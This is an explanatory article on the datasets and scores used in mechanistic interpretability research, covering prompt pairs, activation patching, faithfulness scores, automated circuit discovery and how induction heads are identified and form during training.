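# Datasets for Induction and Factual-Recall Circuits, and How They Are Used to Compare Mechanistic Findings

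## Circuits, prompt pairs and the faithfulness score

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its output. Its best-known product in work on language models is the circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Much of this work studies induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and factual recall, in which it completes a statement such as "The Space Needle is in". Researchers cannot test a circuit on every text a model might receive, so they base each claim on a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour and a score computed from the model's answers.

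### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

Nearly all the models in circuit research are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, so the final vector at each position is the sum of the starting vector and the components' outputs at that position. The model's last matrix turns this sum into logits.

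An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to 1, then adds a transformed weighted average of their vectors to the stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It passes the vector there through simple units called neurons and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early circuit work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

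Because the stream is a sum, a later component reads the output of every earlier one. Each such connection is an edge, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small. The paper defines a task's circuit as the smallest part of this graph whose behaviour on the task is faithful to that of the whole model. A circuit claim therefore means that the model would still give much the same answers if every edge outside the circuit were overwritten. Most studies also assign a role to each component in the circuit, which needs separate evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically show only that their set of components is sufficient, not that it is the smallest, and that the result holds only for the kind of prompts they tested.

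### Prompt pairs

A circuit dataset has four parts. The clean prompt is an input on which the model shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt closely matches it, but the information that determines the answer is missing or changed. Each pair of prompts has a correct answer token and usually an incorrect one for comparison. The metric is a single number, calculated from the model's output, that measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer.

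Induction and factual recall both fit this form. The clean induction prompt below comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). Its corrupted partner and wrong answer are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the model splits both surnames after "Durs". The factual pair comes from a set of 190 examples that Hanna and colleagues built from countries and their capitals.

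| | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs | Tirana, the capital of |
| Corrupted prompt | Vernon Durston and Petunia Durs | Brasilia, the capital of |
| Correct and wrong answer | "ley" and "ton" | "Albania" and "Brazil" |
| Metric | logit of "ley" minus logit of "ton" | logit of "Albania" minus logit of "Brazil" |

The answer to the induction prompt is in the prompt itself, where "ley" has already followed "Durs" once, while the model has to recall the answer to the factual prompt from training. But Dursley is a surname from the Harry Potter novels, so a model trained on text about them might also complete "Durs" from memory, without using the earlier mention. The corrupted prompt partly controls for this, because a model relying on memory alone would still answer "ley" after seeing "Durston". Conmy and colleagues used the negative log-probability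 of the correct token, a metric that doesn't require a wrong answer for comparison.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda corrupt the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" in several ways. Replacing it with "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so any difference in the model's internal values relates to the landmark and the facts about it. Using an Italian version of the sentence instead picks out the parts of the model that track language. A pair that ends in "the city of" and "the country of" picks out the parts that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model retrieves. The experiment misses components that respond alike to both prompts. For example, a pair about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries can reveal the components that handle the person, but not those that establish that the answer should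 be a country. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

The choice of metric matters almost as much. Most studies of this kind use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong token. If a component raises both logits equally, perhaps because it detects that a place name should come next, its effect cancels out. The logit difference also suits the residual stream, where the components' contributions are added together. Apart from a rescaling step before the output, a head that writes one unit in favour of "Albania" adds one unit to the difference whatever the other components do. Probabilities don't add up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on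 the starting probability.

The logit difference rises when the correct answer's logit goes up, but also when the wrong answer's logit goes down. On a corrupted prompt the wrong answer usually has the higher logit, so an intervention that simply damages the model can look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. It requires no wrong answer and covers the model's whole output, including variation unrelated to the task.

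### Indirect object identification

Much of the method for studying circuits was developed on a third task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling the slots with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, and the indirect object's logit was the higher of the two in 99.3 percent of cases.

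The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name. Two of the 26 are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and normally promote the token that followed it. In this circuit, their output instead signals where the repeated name first appeared.

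Researchers often use IOI to compare methods or findings. *MIB* includes it as one of the most studied tasks in the field, with 40,000 newly generated prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for using it: the answer is a single token, the templates vary along controlled dimensions, and there is a large literature to compare against.

The name "IOI" covers more than one dataset, however. GPT-2 small reaches 79.7 percent accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* and 92 percent in tests by Mueller and colleagues, who count an answer as right only when it is the model's top choice among all tokens. Wang and colleagues report 99.3 percent, but they require only that the model rate "Mary" as more likely than "John". The corrupted prompts also differ. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the sentence, whereas Hanna and colleagues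 change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as answers. Two "IOI" circuits may therefore explain somewhat different behaviors.

### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run, to see how the output changes. The example below applies it to the factual pair from the table.

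1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "Tirana, the capital of" and saves the output of every component at every position.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it "Brasilia, the capital of" and notes that the metric now favours Brazil.
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives it the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one value, say the output of one attention head at the last token, with the value saved from the clean run. All later components then compute their outputs from the altered stream.

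If the metric moves towards Albania, the overwritten value carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher repeats the third step for other heads, layers and positions, and averages over many prompt pairs. A researcher can also patch a single edge, so that one later component receives the substituted value and the others receive the original. Wang and colleagues developed one such technique, path patching, to separate a head's direct influence on the output from its influence through other heads.

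The three steps above describe denoising, which places a clean value in a corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising places a corrupted value in a clean run to test whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show that the two can give different results. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that raises "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the neuron needs both.

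Redundant components produce the opposite pattern. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the final name in the IOI task, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that are normally inactive copied the name instead. A noising experiment on its own can therefore make an important head look dispensable. Denoising works better when any one of several components is enough to produce the answer.

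A component can carry relevant information even when patching it leaves the output unchanged. In the Nobel example, the early head carries half of what the neuron needs, but patching it alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the same three passes to non-specialists using the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere in the model, an inference that fails in the Nobel example.

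Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the main choice is what to replace it with. Zero ablation, the simplest option, substitutes zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, and did so within each template so that a given position always held the same part of speech.

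A third option is to take the replacement from a corrupted prompt, as noising does. Mueller and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, often called resampling ablation or interchange intervention, because it only sets a component to values the model really produces. A noise-based variant needs no second prompt. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, then restores clean values one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against it because the outcome depends heavily on the amount of noise, and with slightly too little, the model can still give the right answer.

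### The faithfulness score

Researchers patch one component at a time to find candidates for a circuit. To test the finished circuit, they ablate everything outside it at once and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Hanna and colleagues ablate edges. They run the model on the clean prompt, and each component still receives the sum of its incoming edges, but edges outside the circuit carry their values from the corrupted prompt. This is an ordinary clean run if the circuit contains every edge, and amounts to a run on the corrupted prompt if it contains none.

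Faithfulness expresses the result as a fraction:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the metric, normally averaged over the test prompts; C is the circuit; G is the full model; and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues chose this version from several in use because scores of 0 and 1 have clear meanings. A score of 0 means the circuit does only as well on m as the empty model, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the full model.

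For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit, and −1 for the empty model, which gives the wrong answer a higher logit, as it would on a prompt about Brasilia. Then f = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8, so the circuit's logit difference is four fifths of the way from the empty model's to the full model's.

Older percentages do not always follow this formula. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit directly with the full model and found a gap of 0.46, which is 13 percent of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so they credited the circuit with 87 percent of the model's performance. The same calculation on the invented numbers gives 3/4, or 75 percent, while the formula gives 80 percent. Some published scores differ only because they were calculated differently.

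Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that f can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, even though it looks like a percentage. It exceeds 1 when the circuit outscores the full model. If the circuit in the example had a logit difference of 5, f would be 6/5, or 1.2. This can happen when a circuit omits components that work against the correct answer, such as the two heads in the IOI task that lower the logit of the name they attend to. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a search could miss half the helpful components, omit all the harmful ones, and appear to have recovered the full behaviour. They regard the problem as unsolved.

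The score falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty model. In the example, a logit difference of −2 would give a score of −1/5, or −0.2. A circuit might score below 0 if it includes components that promote the wrong answer but leaves out the ones that normally outweigh them.

Scores on single prompts can also be extreme because the denominator is small. A shortfall of half a logit lowers the score by only 0.1 when the full and empty models are 5 logits apart, but by 1 when they are 0.5 apart. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that very poor scores on individual prompts tend to occur where the model's own behaviour is weak, and concluded that many of them reflect how the score is defined more than a defect in the circuit.

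Whether 1.2 is a good score depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues distinguish two aims that earlier studies often conflated. One is to find the components that help the model do a task, in which case a higher score is better. The other is to account for everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes, in which case the ideal score is 1, and 1.2 is no better than 0.8.

A faithfulness score depends on the kind of ablation and also on how strictly the test excludes connections outside the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests that keep only the selected edges from tests that keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The looser test keeps many connections that are not part of the circuit, which makes the circuit look more faithful than it is.

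### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. Later papers repeatedly use three procedures that automate this search, and all three start from a set of prompt pairs.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the full graph and removes edges one at a time. It visits the components in order from output to input. For each incoming edge, it substitutes the value from the corrupted prompt and computes the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact and reduced models. If the removal increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Otherwise, it restores the edge. A higher threshold generally leaves a smaller circuit. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC selected 68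 of the roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified.

Because removals are permanent, the order of testing can affect the result. If two heads do the same job, ACDC may remove the first one it tests without loss and then have to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues saw order affect their results in one case, the induction task. The type of ablation also mattered on two tiny transformers built to run a known program, where ACDC did poorly with corrupted values but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

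The main drawback of ACDC is the amount of compute it needs, because every test requires another pass through the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe this amount as exponential in the number of components. That seems too high, because the algorithm tests each edge once and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. ACDC still needs a lot of compute on a large model.

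Their alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, on the clean and corrupted prompts, show how much each component's output changes between the two. The backward pass, on the clean prompt, supplies the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a small change in what a component reads. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

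score = (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

For example, if the output changes by 2 units and the metric falls by 0.3 per unit, EAP estimates that patching the edge would lower the metric by 0.6. It then ranks the edges by the absolute value of these estimates and keeps the top k.

This estimate assumes that the metric is linear, which it often is not. On a small model that fills in parameter names in Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP scores and the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated those effects by about a factor of two. EAP also scores an edge as irrelevant when the gradient at the clean prompt is zero, even if patching in the other prompt's activation would change the metric a great deal. This happens to every edge when the metric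 is KL divergence, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, and the gradient at a minimum is zero.

Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) as a remedy. It blends the vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. In the EAP score, this average replaces the single gradient and is still multiplied by the change in u's output. An edge that looks irrelevant at the clean prompt can now get a high score from the gradients at the blends, and KL divergence becomes usable. Each blend requires its own gradient, but five blends were enough in their experiments. On the capital-and-country prompts, EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher in faithfulness than EAP circuits at every circuit size they tried.

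All three procedures average over the prompt pairs before selecting which edges to keep, so they return one circuit per dataset. Rai and colleagues observe that no step in this workflow checks whether the model handles all the prompts the same way.

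## Repeated random tokens and the scores that pick out induction heads

Researchers at Anthropic described the induction circuit in 2021, before these search procedures existed. They found it by studying the weights and attention patterns of a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The weights of larger models are much harder to interpret, so researchers usually look for induction heads by running the model on repeated random tokens and scoring each head.

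### The two-step circuit

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to that key's position. A separate set of weights determines what the head copies from there.

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again. The circuit predicts B in two steps:

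1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At the position of B, it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was A.
2. An induction head in the second layer computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Its query at the second A matches the key at B, so it attends to B and raises B's logit.

The circuit needs two layers because a head computes its attention to a position from only two vectors, the one at that position and the one at the current position. In the first layer, the vector at B contains nothing about the token before it. Another head has to add that information in an earlier layer, because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) mention in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that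 a single layer can still perform induction in theory if the model's vectors are exponentially larger.

An induction circuit needs at least two heads, and some models use a different method. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of one such method in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In this method, an early head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Other induction heads match several recent tokens instead of one.

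### Why the tokens are random

Olsson and colleagues wanted to find induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, where they could not trace the mechanism through the weights. They therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

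Ordinary text would be a poor test of this definition, because a model can complete familiar names such as "Dursley" from memory. A simple copying head could also produce the right answer by attending to any earlier token that often follows the current one. In a repeated random sequence, knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help, so the model can't predict the first copy and has to use it to predict the second.

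### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times after a start-of-sequence token. They averaged each head's score over 10 such examples. Aoyama and colleagues use a simpler version from TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, in which 50 random tokens appear twice. For a sequence of n tokens shown twice, the score is

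prefix-matching score = (1/n) × the sum of a(i, i − n + 1) for i from n + 1 to 2n

Here a(i, j) is the head's attention weight from position i to position j. The formula uses one weight for each token in the second copy. In the sequence K M Q T K M Q T, n is 4, so the formula uses four weights. The weights in the fourth column of the table are invented for illustration.

| Current token | Earlier occurrence | Attention that counts | Head's weight | Weight under uniform attention |
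|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, position 5 | position 1 | to M, position 2 | 0.9 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| M, position 6 | position 2 | to Q, position 3 | 0.7 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Q, position 7 | position 3 | to T, position 4 | 0.8 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| T, position 8 | position 4 | to K, position 5 | 0.6 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The head scores 0.75, while a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.16. This uniform baseline falls as the sequence gets longer. It is about 0.014 for 50 tokens shown twice, so a score of 0.16 would be more than ten times the baseline there, although it only equals the baseline in the eight-token example.

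Published versions of the score differ slightly. The formula in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) leaves out the last token of the second copy, which would change the example's score to 0.8, the average of the other three weights. The omission has little effect on that paper's test, which uses 1,000 common tokens shown twice.

The choice of vocabulary can also affect the scores. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ran the test on SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech tokens, using random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. The scores were distributed similarly across the heads in all three cases, but their size varied with the type of input.

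### The copying and in-context learning scores

Prefix matching depends only on where a head attends. The copying score measures whether the head then promotes the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues computed it from a sequence of 25 random tokens in four steps:

1. They multiplied the head's output by the model's final matrix, which gives its direct effect on each logit and leaves out anything later layers do with the output.
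2. They subtracted the average effect, because raising every logit equally does not change the model's prediction.
3. They applied a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so that only the logits the head raised still counted.
4. They divided the increase for the attended token by the increase for all the tokens in the sample. They then rescaled the result so that −1 means the head raises only other tokens and 1 means it raises only the attended one.

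Suppose a head attends to M, and its effects on K, M, Q and T after the second step are −2, 3, 1 and −2. The ReLU turns these into 0, 3, 1 and 0, so M receives three quarters of the total increase. Without the ReLU, the four effects would add up to zero and M's share would be undefined. But the ReLU also discards how much a head lowers each logit, so a head that suppresses the attended token can get the same score of −1 as a head that only raises other tokens.

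The in-context learning score measures the whole model on ordinary text. It is the model's loss on the 500th token of a passage minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the average loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 nats at token 500, the score is −0.4 nats, which means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times higher at the later position.

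Olsson and colleagues chose these two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but found that others led to the same conclusions. The score does not measure general ability. After early training, it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better throughout the text, but had gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. A model can also get a better score by becoming worse at ordinary prediction, because context can then help with more tokens. Olsson and colleagues think this is probably why removing most other kinds of head increased measured in-context learning in their small attention-only models.

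### Thirty-four models during training

Olsson and colleagues applied these measurements to 34 models, each trained once, and repeated them on snapshots saved during training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and 200 snapshots each, which provide most of the evidence about timing. The full-scale models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but only 14 or 15 snapshots each.

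In models with more than one layer, the scores changed together early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The small models changed earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion. Before this window, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at token 50. Afterwards, the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window, and the training loss curve showed a small bump. Ordinary one-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

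After the window, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where the name had already appeared. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect this error from a model that had just learned induction.

Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture, because two changes that happen together need not be cause and effect. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a learned mixture of the keys at its own position and the previous one, which performs the previous-token head's function within a single layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that such an experiment was needed because ablating a head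 in a trained model shows only that the model needs the head at that point, not that the head's formation produced the ability.

Olsson and colleagues also ran such ablations, replacing one head's output at a time with zeros while holding the later heads' attention patterns fixed. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They called the results for small models with MLPs only suggestive, since ablating a head can also disrupt the MLP layers that read its output. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, which would have taken much more compute, so the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is correlational.

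They also proposed a rival explanation, that during the window a model might learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. Larger models have more heads available for such mechanisms, so results from small models may not carry over.

Two outside researchers published replications with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. Tom Lieberum found heads that met the behavioural definition of an induction head in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly in the middle and later layers.

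Whether induction heads drive in-context learning in general is still disputed, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes. One alternative is the function-vector head, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked both kinds of head through the training of seven Pythia models, which have public training snapshots. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy on tasks shown by example began to rise around when induction heads appeared, but it kept rising long after their scores had levelled off. That fits with induction heads contributing early, though something else must account for the later gains.

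### When induction heads form

Researchers now also use the prefix-matching score to study what determines when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per training update) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). They took the start of the sharp rise in the best head's score as the emergence point. After adding public Pythia models, they fitted

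N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where N is the number of training tokens at emergence, B the batch size, C the context size and T a constant of about 570,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size increases the number of tokens needed by 55 percent but reduces the number of updates by about 23 percent.

The predictions correlated with the observed values (r = 0.986), and model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest model Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves had 350 million parameters. Their result suggests that the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens partly reflected how Olsson and colleagues trained their models.

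The formula doesn't fully explain that window, however. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192. With those settings, the formula puts the change at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but they observed it at 1 to 3 billion. Their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change, and their sequences were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues tested.

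Whether induction heads form also depends on the content of the training text. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish how often a token recurs (frequency) from how often the same token follows it again (reliability). They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 whenever reliability was at least 0.3, but never formed at a reliability of 0.1, however often tokens recurred. On natural text, they did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Lieberum had earlier found that a model could easily learn induction from synthetic text with a context of four tokens, and he suspected that the minimum context length depends more on the data than on the model.

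*Patterning* (2026) provides more direct evidence that repeated patterns in the training text cause the heads to form. The researchers raised or lowered the training weight of tokens that fit the induction pattern. Raising the weight made heads' prefix-matching scores rise earlier and reach higher values. Suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compares the timing of induction with that of other changes inside a 14-million-parameter model. It uses frequent snapshots from training to measure how strongly tokens in different sequences influence one another. The scores of the heads that became induction heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens jumped, while the influence between other tokens barely changed.

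In three larger models with about a billion active parameters each, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the induction circuit was complete after 6 to 25 billion tokens of training. By then it had reached its final size of three to six heads, and it hardly changed over the remaining 300 billion to 5 trillion tokens. In two of the models, attention sinks, in which heads concentrate their attention on the first token, developed much later as a separate event. OLMo 1B had its induction circuit by 23 billion tokens but reached the halfway mark for attention sinks only at 264 billion.

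These dates are later than the ones Aoyama and colleagues report, partly because they mark when the set of heads had settled, while Aoyama and colleagues recorded when scores started to rise. Snapshot spacing also limits precision. Aoyama and colleagues left out the OLMo models because the first usable snapshot comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) mathematically analyzes a minimal model that has three learnable parameters and reads a list of item-label pairs. For long lists, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the number of pairs. The head counts as present once all three parameters exceed one half, a cut-off that has no direct counterpart in a full-sized model.

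### Where the scores mislead

In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, so they met only half the definition of an induction head. They called these "anti-copying" heads and left them unexplained. Because the copying score includes a ReLU step, a negative score alone doesn't show that such a head lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

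Low copying scores can also result from how copying is measured. The score counts only direct effects, so it can miss a head whose output must be processed by later layers before it affects the prediction. This may be why one head in the 13-billion-parameter model, which helped translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Olsson and colleagues also accidentally left the start-of-sequence token out of the copying test, and reported that this can give some genuine prefix-matching heads anomalously low scores.

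Later papers disagree about whether copying should count when identifying induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching is enough. It cites an experiment in which removing heads in order of their copying scores reduced total copying almost evenly from the start, which suggests that nearly every head copies to some extent.

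*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides evidence for the other side. It searched for the training examples that promote induction heads and found that a measure based only on prefix matching worked less well than one that also covered what the head writes. The findings are compatible because prefix matching may be the better way to distinguish induction heads from other heads, even though it leaves out half of what they do.

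Induction scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* tracks the top 2 percent of heads. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, that rule would select three, regardless of how many strong induction heads the model had. The choice of score can also determine whether a model seems to have induction heads at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models on text in which each token was independent of the one before, apart from added repetition. None of these models developed induction heads by the prefix-matching score, but other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour in some of them.

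A more basic problem is that "induction head" has two meanings. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes the mechanistic definition, which is the two-head circuit found in a two-layer model, from the behavioural definition, which is any head that scores highly on repeated random tokens. According to the essay, people often cite behavioural evidence from large models as if it established the two-head mechanism there.

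In small attention-only models, the two definitions largely agree. Olsson and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score correlated well with a weight-based measure of how strongly a head matches tokens through previous-token heads. Even in these models, the two-head description is incomplete. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. The previous-token head kept 99 percent. The induction head kept about 65 percent with a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact one-token matches, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10 percent. Later causal-scrubbing tests also found that induction heads use more paths than the two-head description includes.

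*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) tests how induction builds up across the layers of three larger models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL. Luick gave each model the same 64 random tokens twice, scaled down one token's starting vector by a few percent, and measured how much the vectors at later positions changed. In the early layers, the main effect was at that token's second occurrence. In later layers, it was at the position just before, where the model predicts that token.

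In Gemma this shift happened mostly between layers 15 and 20 of 26, and attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the overall effect. The two-head circuit has no MLPs, so it can't fully describe induction in Gemma. Luick regarded the exact circuit in models of this size as an open question, and nobody appears to have repeated his measurement on newer or larger models.

High scores on random tokens also reveal little about what a head does with ordinary text. The essay suggests that some heads normally process context in complicated ways and perform induction only when random tokens provide nothing else to use. Besides the translation head, it gives the example of four heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The scores alone would put these heads in the same category, because all four rank in the top 10 percent on both prefix matching and copying. On IOI prompts, however, two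 of them promote the correct answer by copying the name that appears only once, while the other two help signal which name is repeated.

The test can also miss heads. In a comment below the essay, its author described an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant context reaching a single head with text from an unrelated passage. For some heads with low induction scores, this made the model noticeably worse at using context. The author could not say whether these heads perform a kind of induction that appears only in natural text or do something else with the context.

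## Induction tests on ordinary text and controlled copying tasks

Researchers have searched web text for natural repeats and designed harder copying tasks to find out what high-scoring heads do on text other than repeated random sequences. They have also removed induction heads from some trained models and trained others that develop fewer of them.

### Repeated pairs in web text

The Dursley prompt only illustrates the induction task that Conmy and colleagues used to compare search methods. The task's data are 40 passages of 300 tokens each from OpenWebText, a public collection of text from web pages. Every passage contains at least one repeated pair, A B ... A B, in which A and B are different tokens. The score covers only the model's predictions immediately after the second A, where the correct next token is B.

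*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) studies a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It identifies one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. Information about position affects where these heads attend but never enters the residual stream, so the model can't use the position-copying method that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. On ordinary text, when the researchers fed a random other passage to every path through the two induction heads, the loss on each token changed by 0.70 on average.

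Conmy and colleagues varied which of the model's 305 edges they kept and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. This let them compare methods without assuming that any published circuit was correct. ACDC did slightly better than two rivals for circuits of more than 20 edges. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used the same model and measure to compare another search method with ACDC. Conmy and colleagues also ran their searches on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, which can't perform induction. As expected, all the methods did much worse. But the two rivals still made some progress when they replaced activations with zeros, which suggests they can find circuits that don't exist.

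The corrupted input is the least controlled part of the design. For all their tasks, Conmy and colleagues take corrupted values from a second set of prompts in which the behaviour is absent, and they don't describe any closer matching for the induction task. A passage chosen only because it lacks the repeated pair also differs from the original in topic and wording. They also ran the search with zeros in place of the corrupted values, but neither replacement isolates the information about the repeat. Web pages also repeat familiar phrases such as "United States", which a model can complete from memory without using induction.

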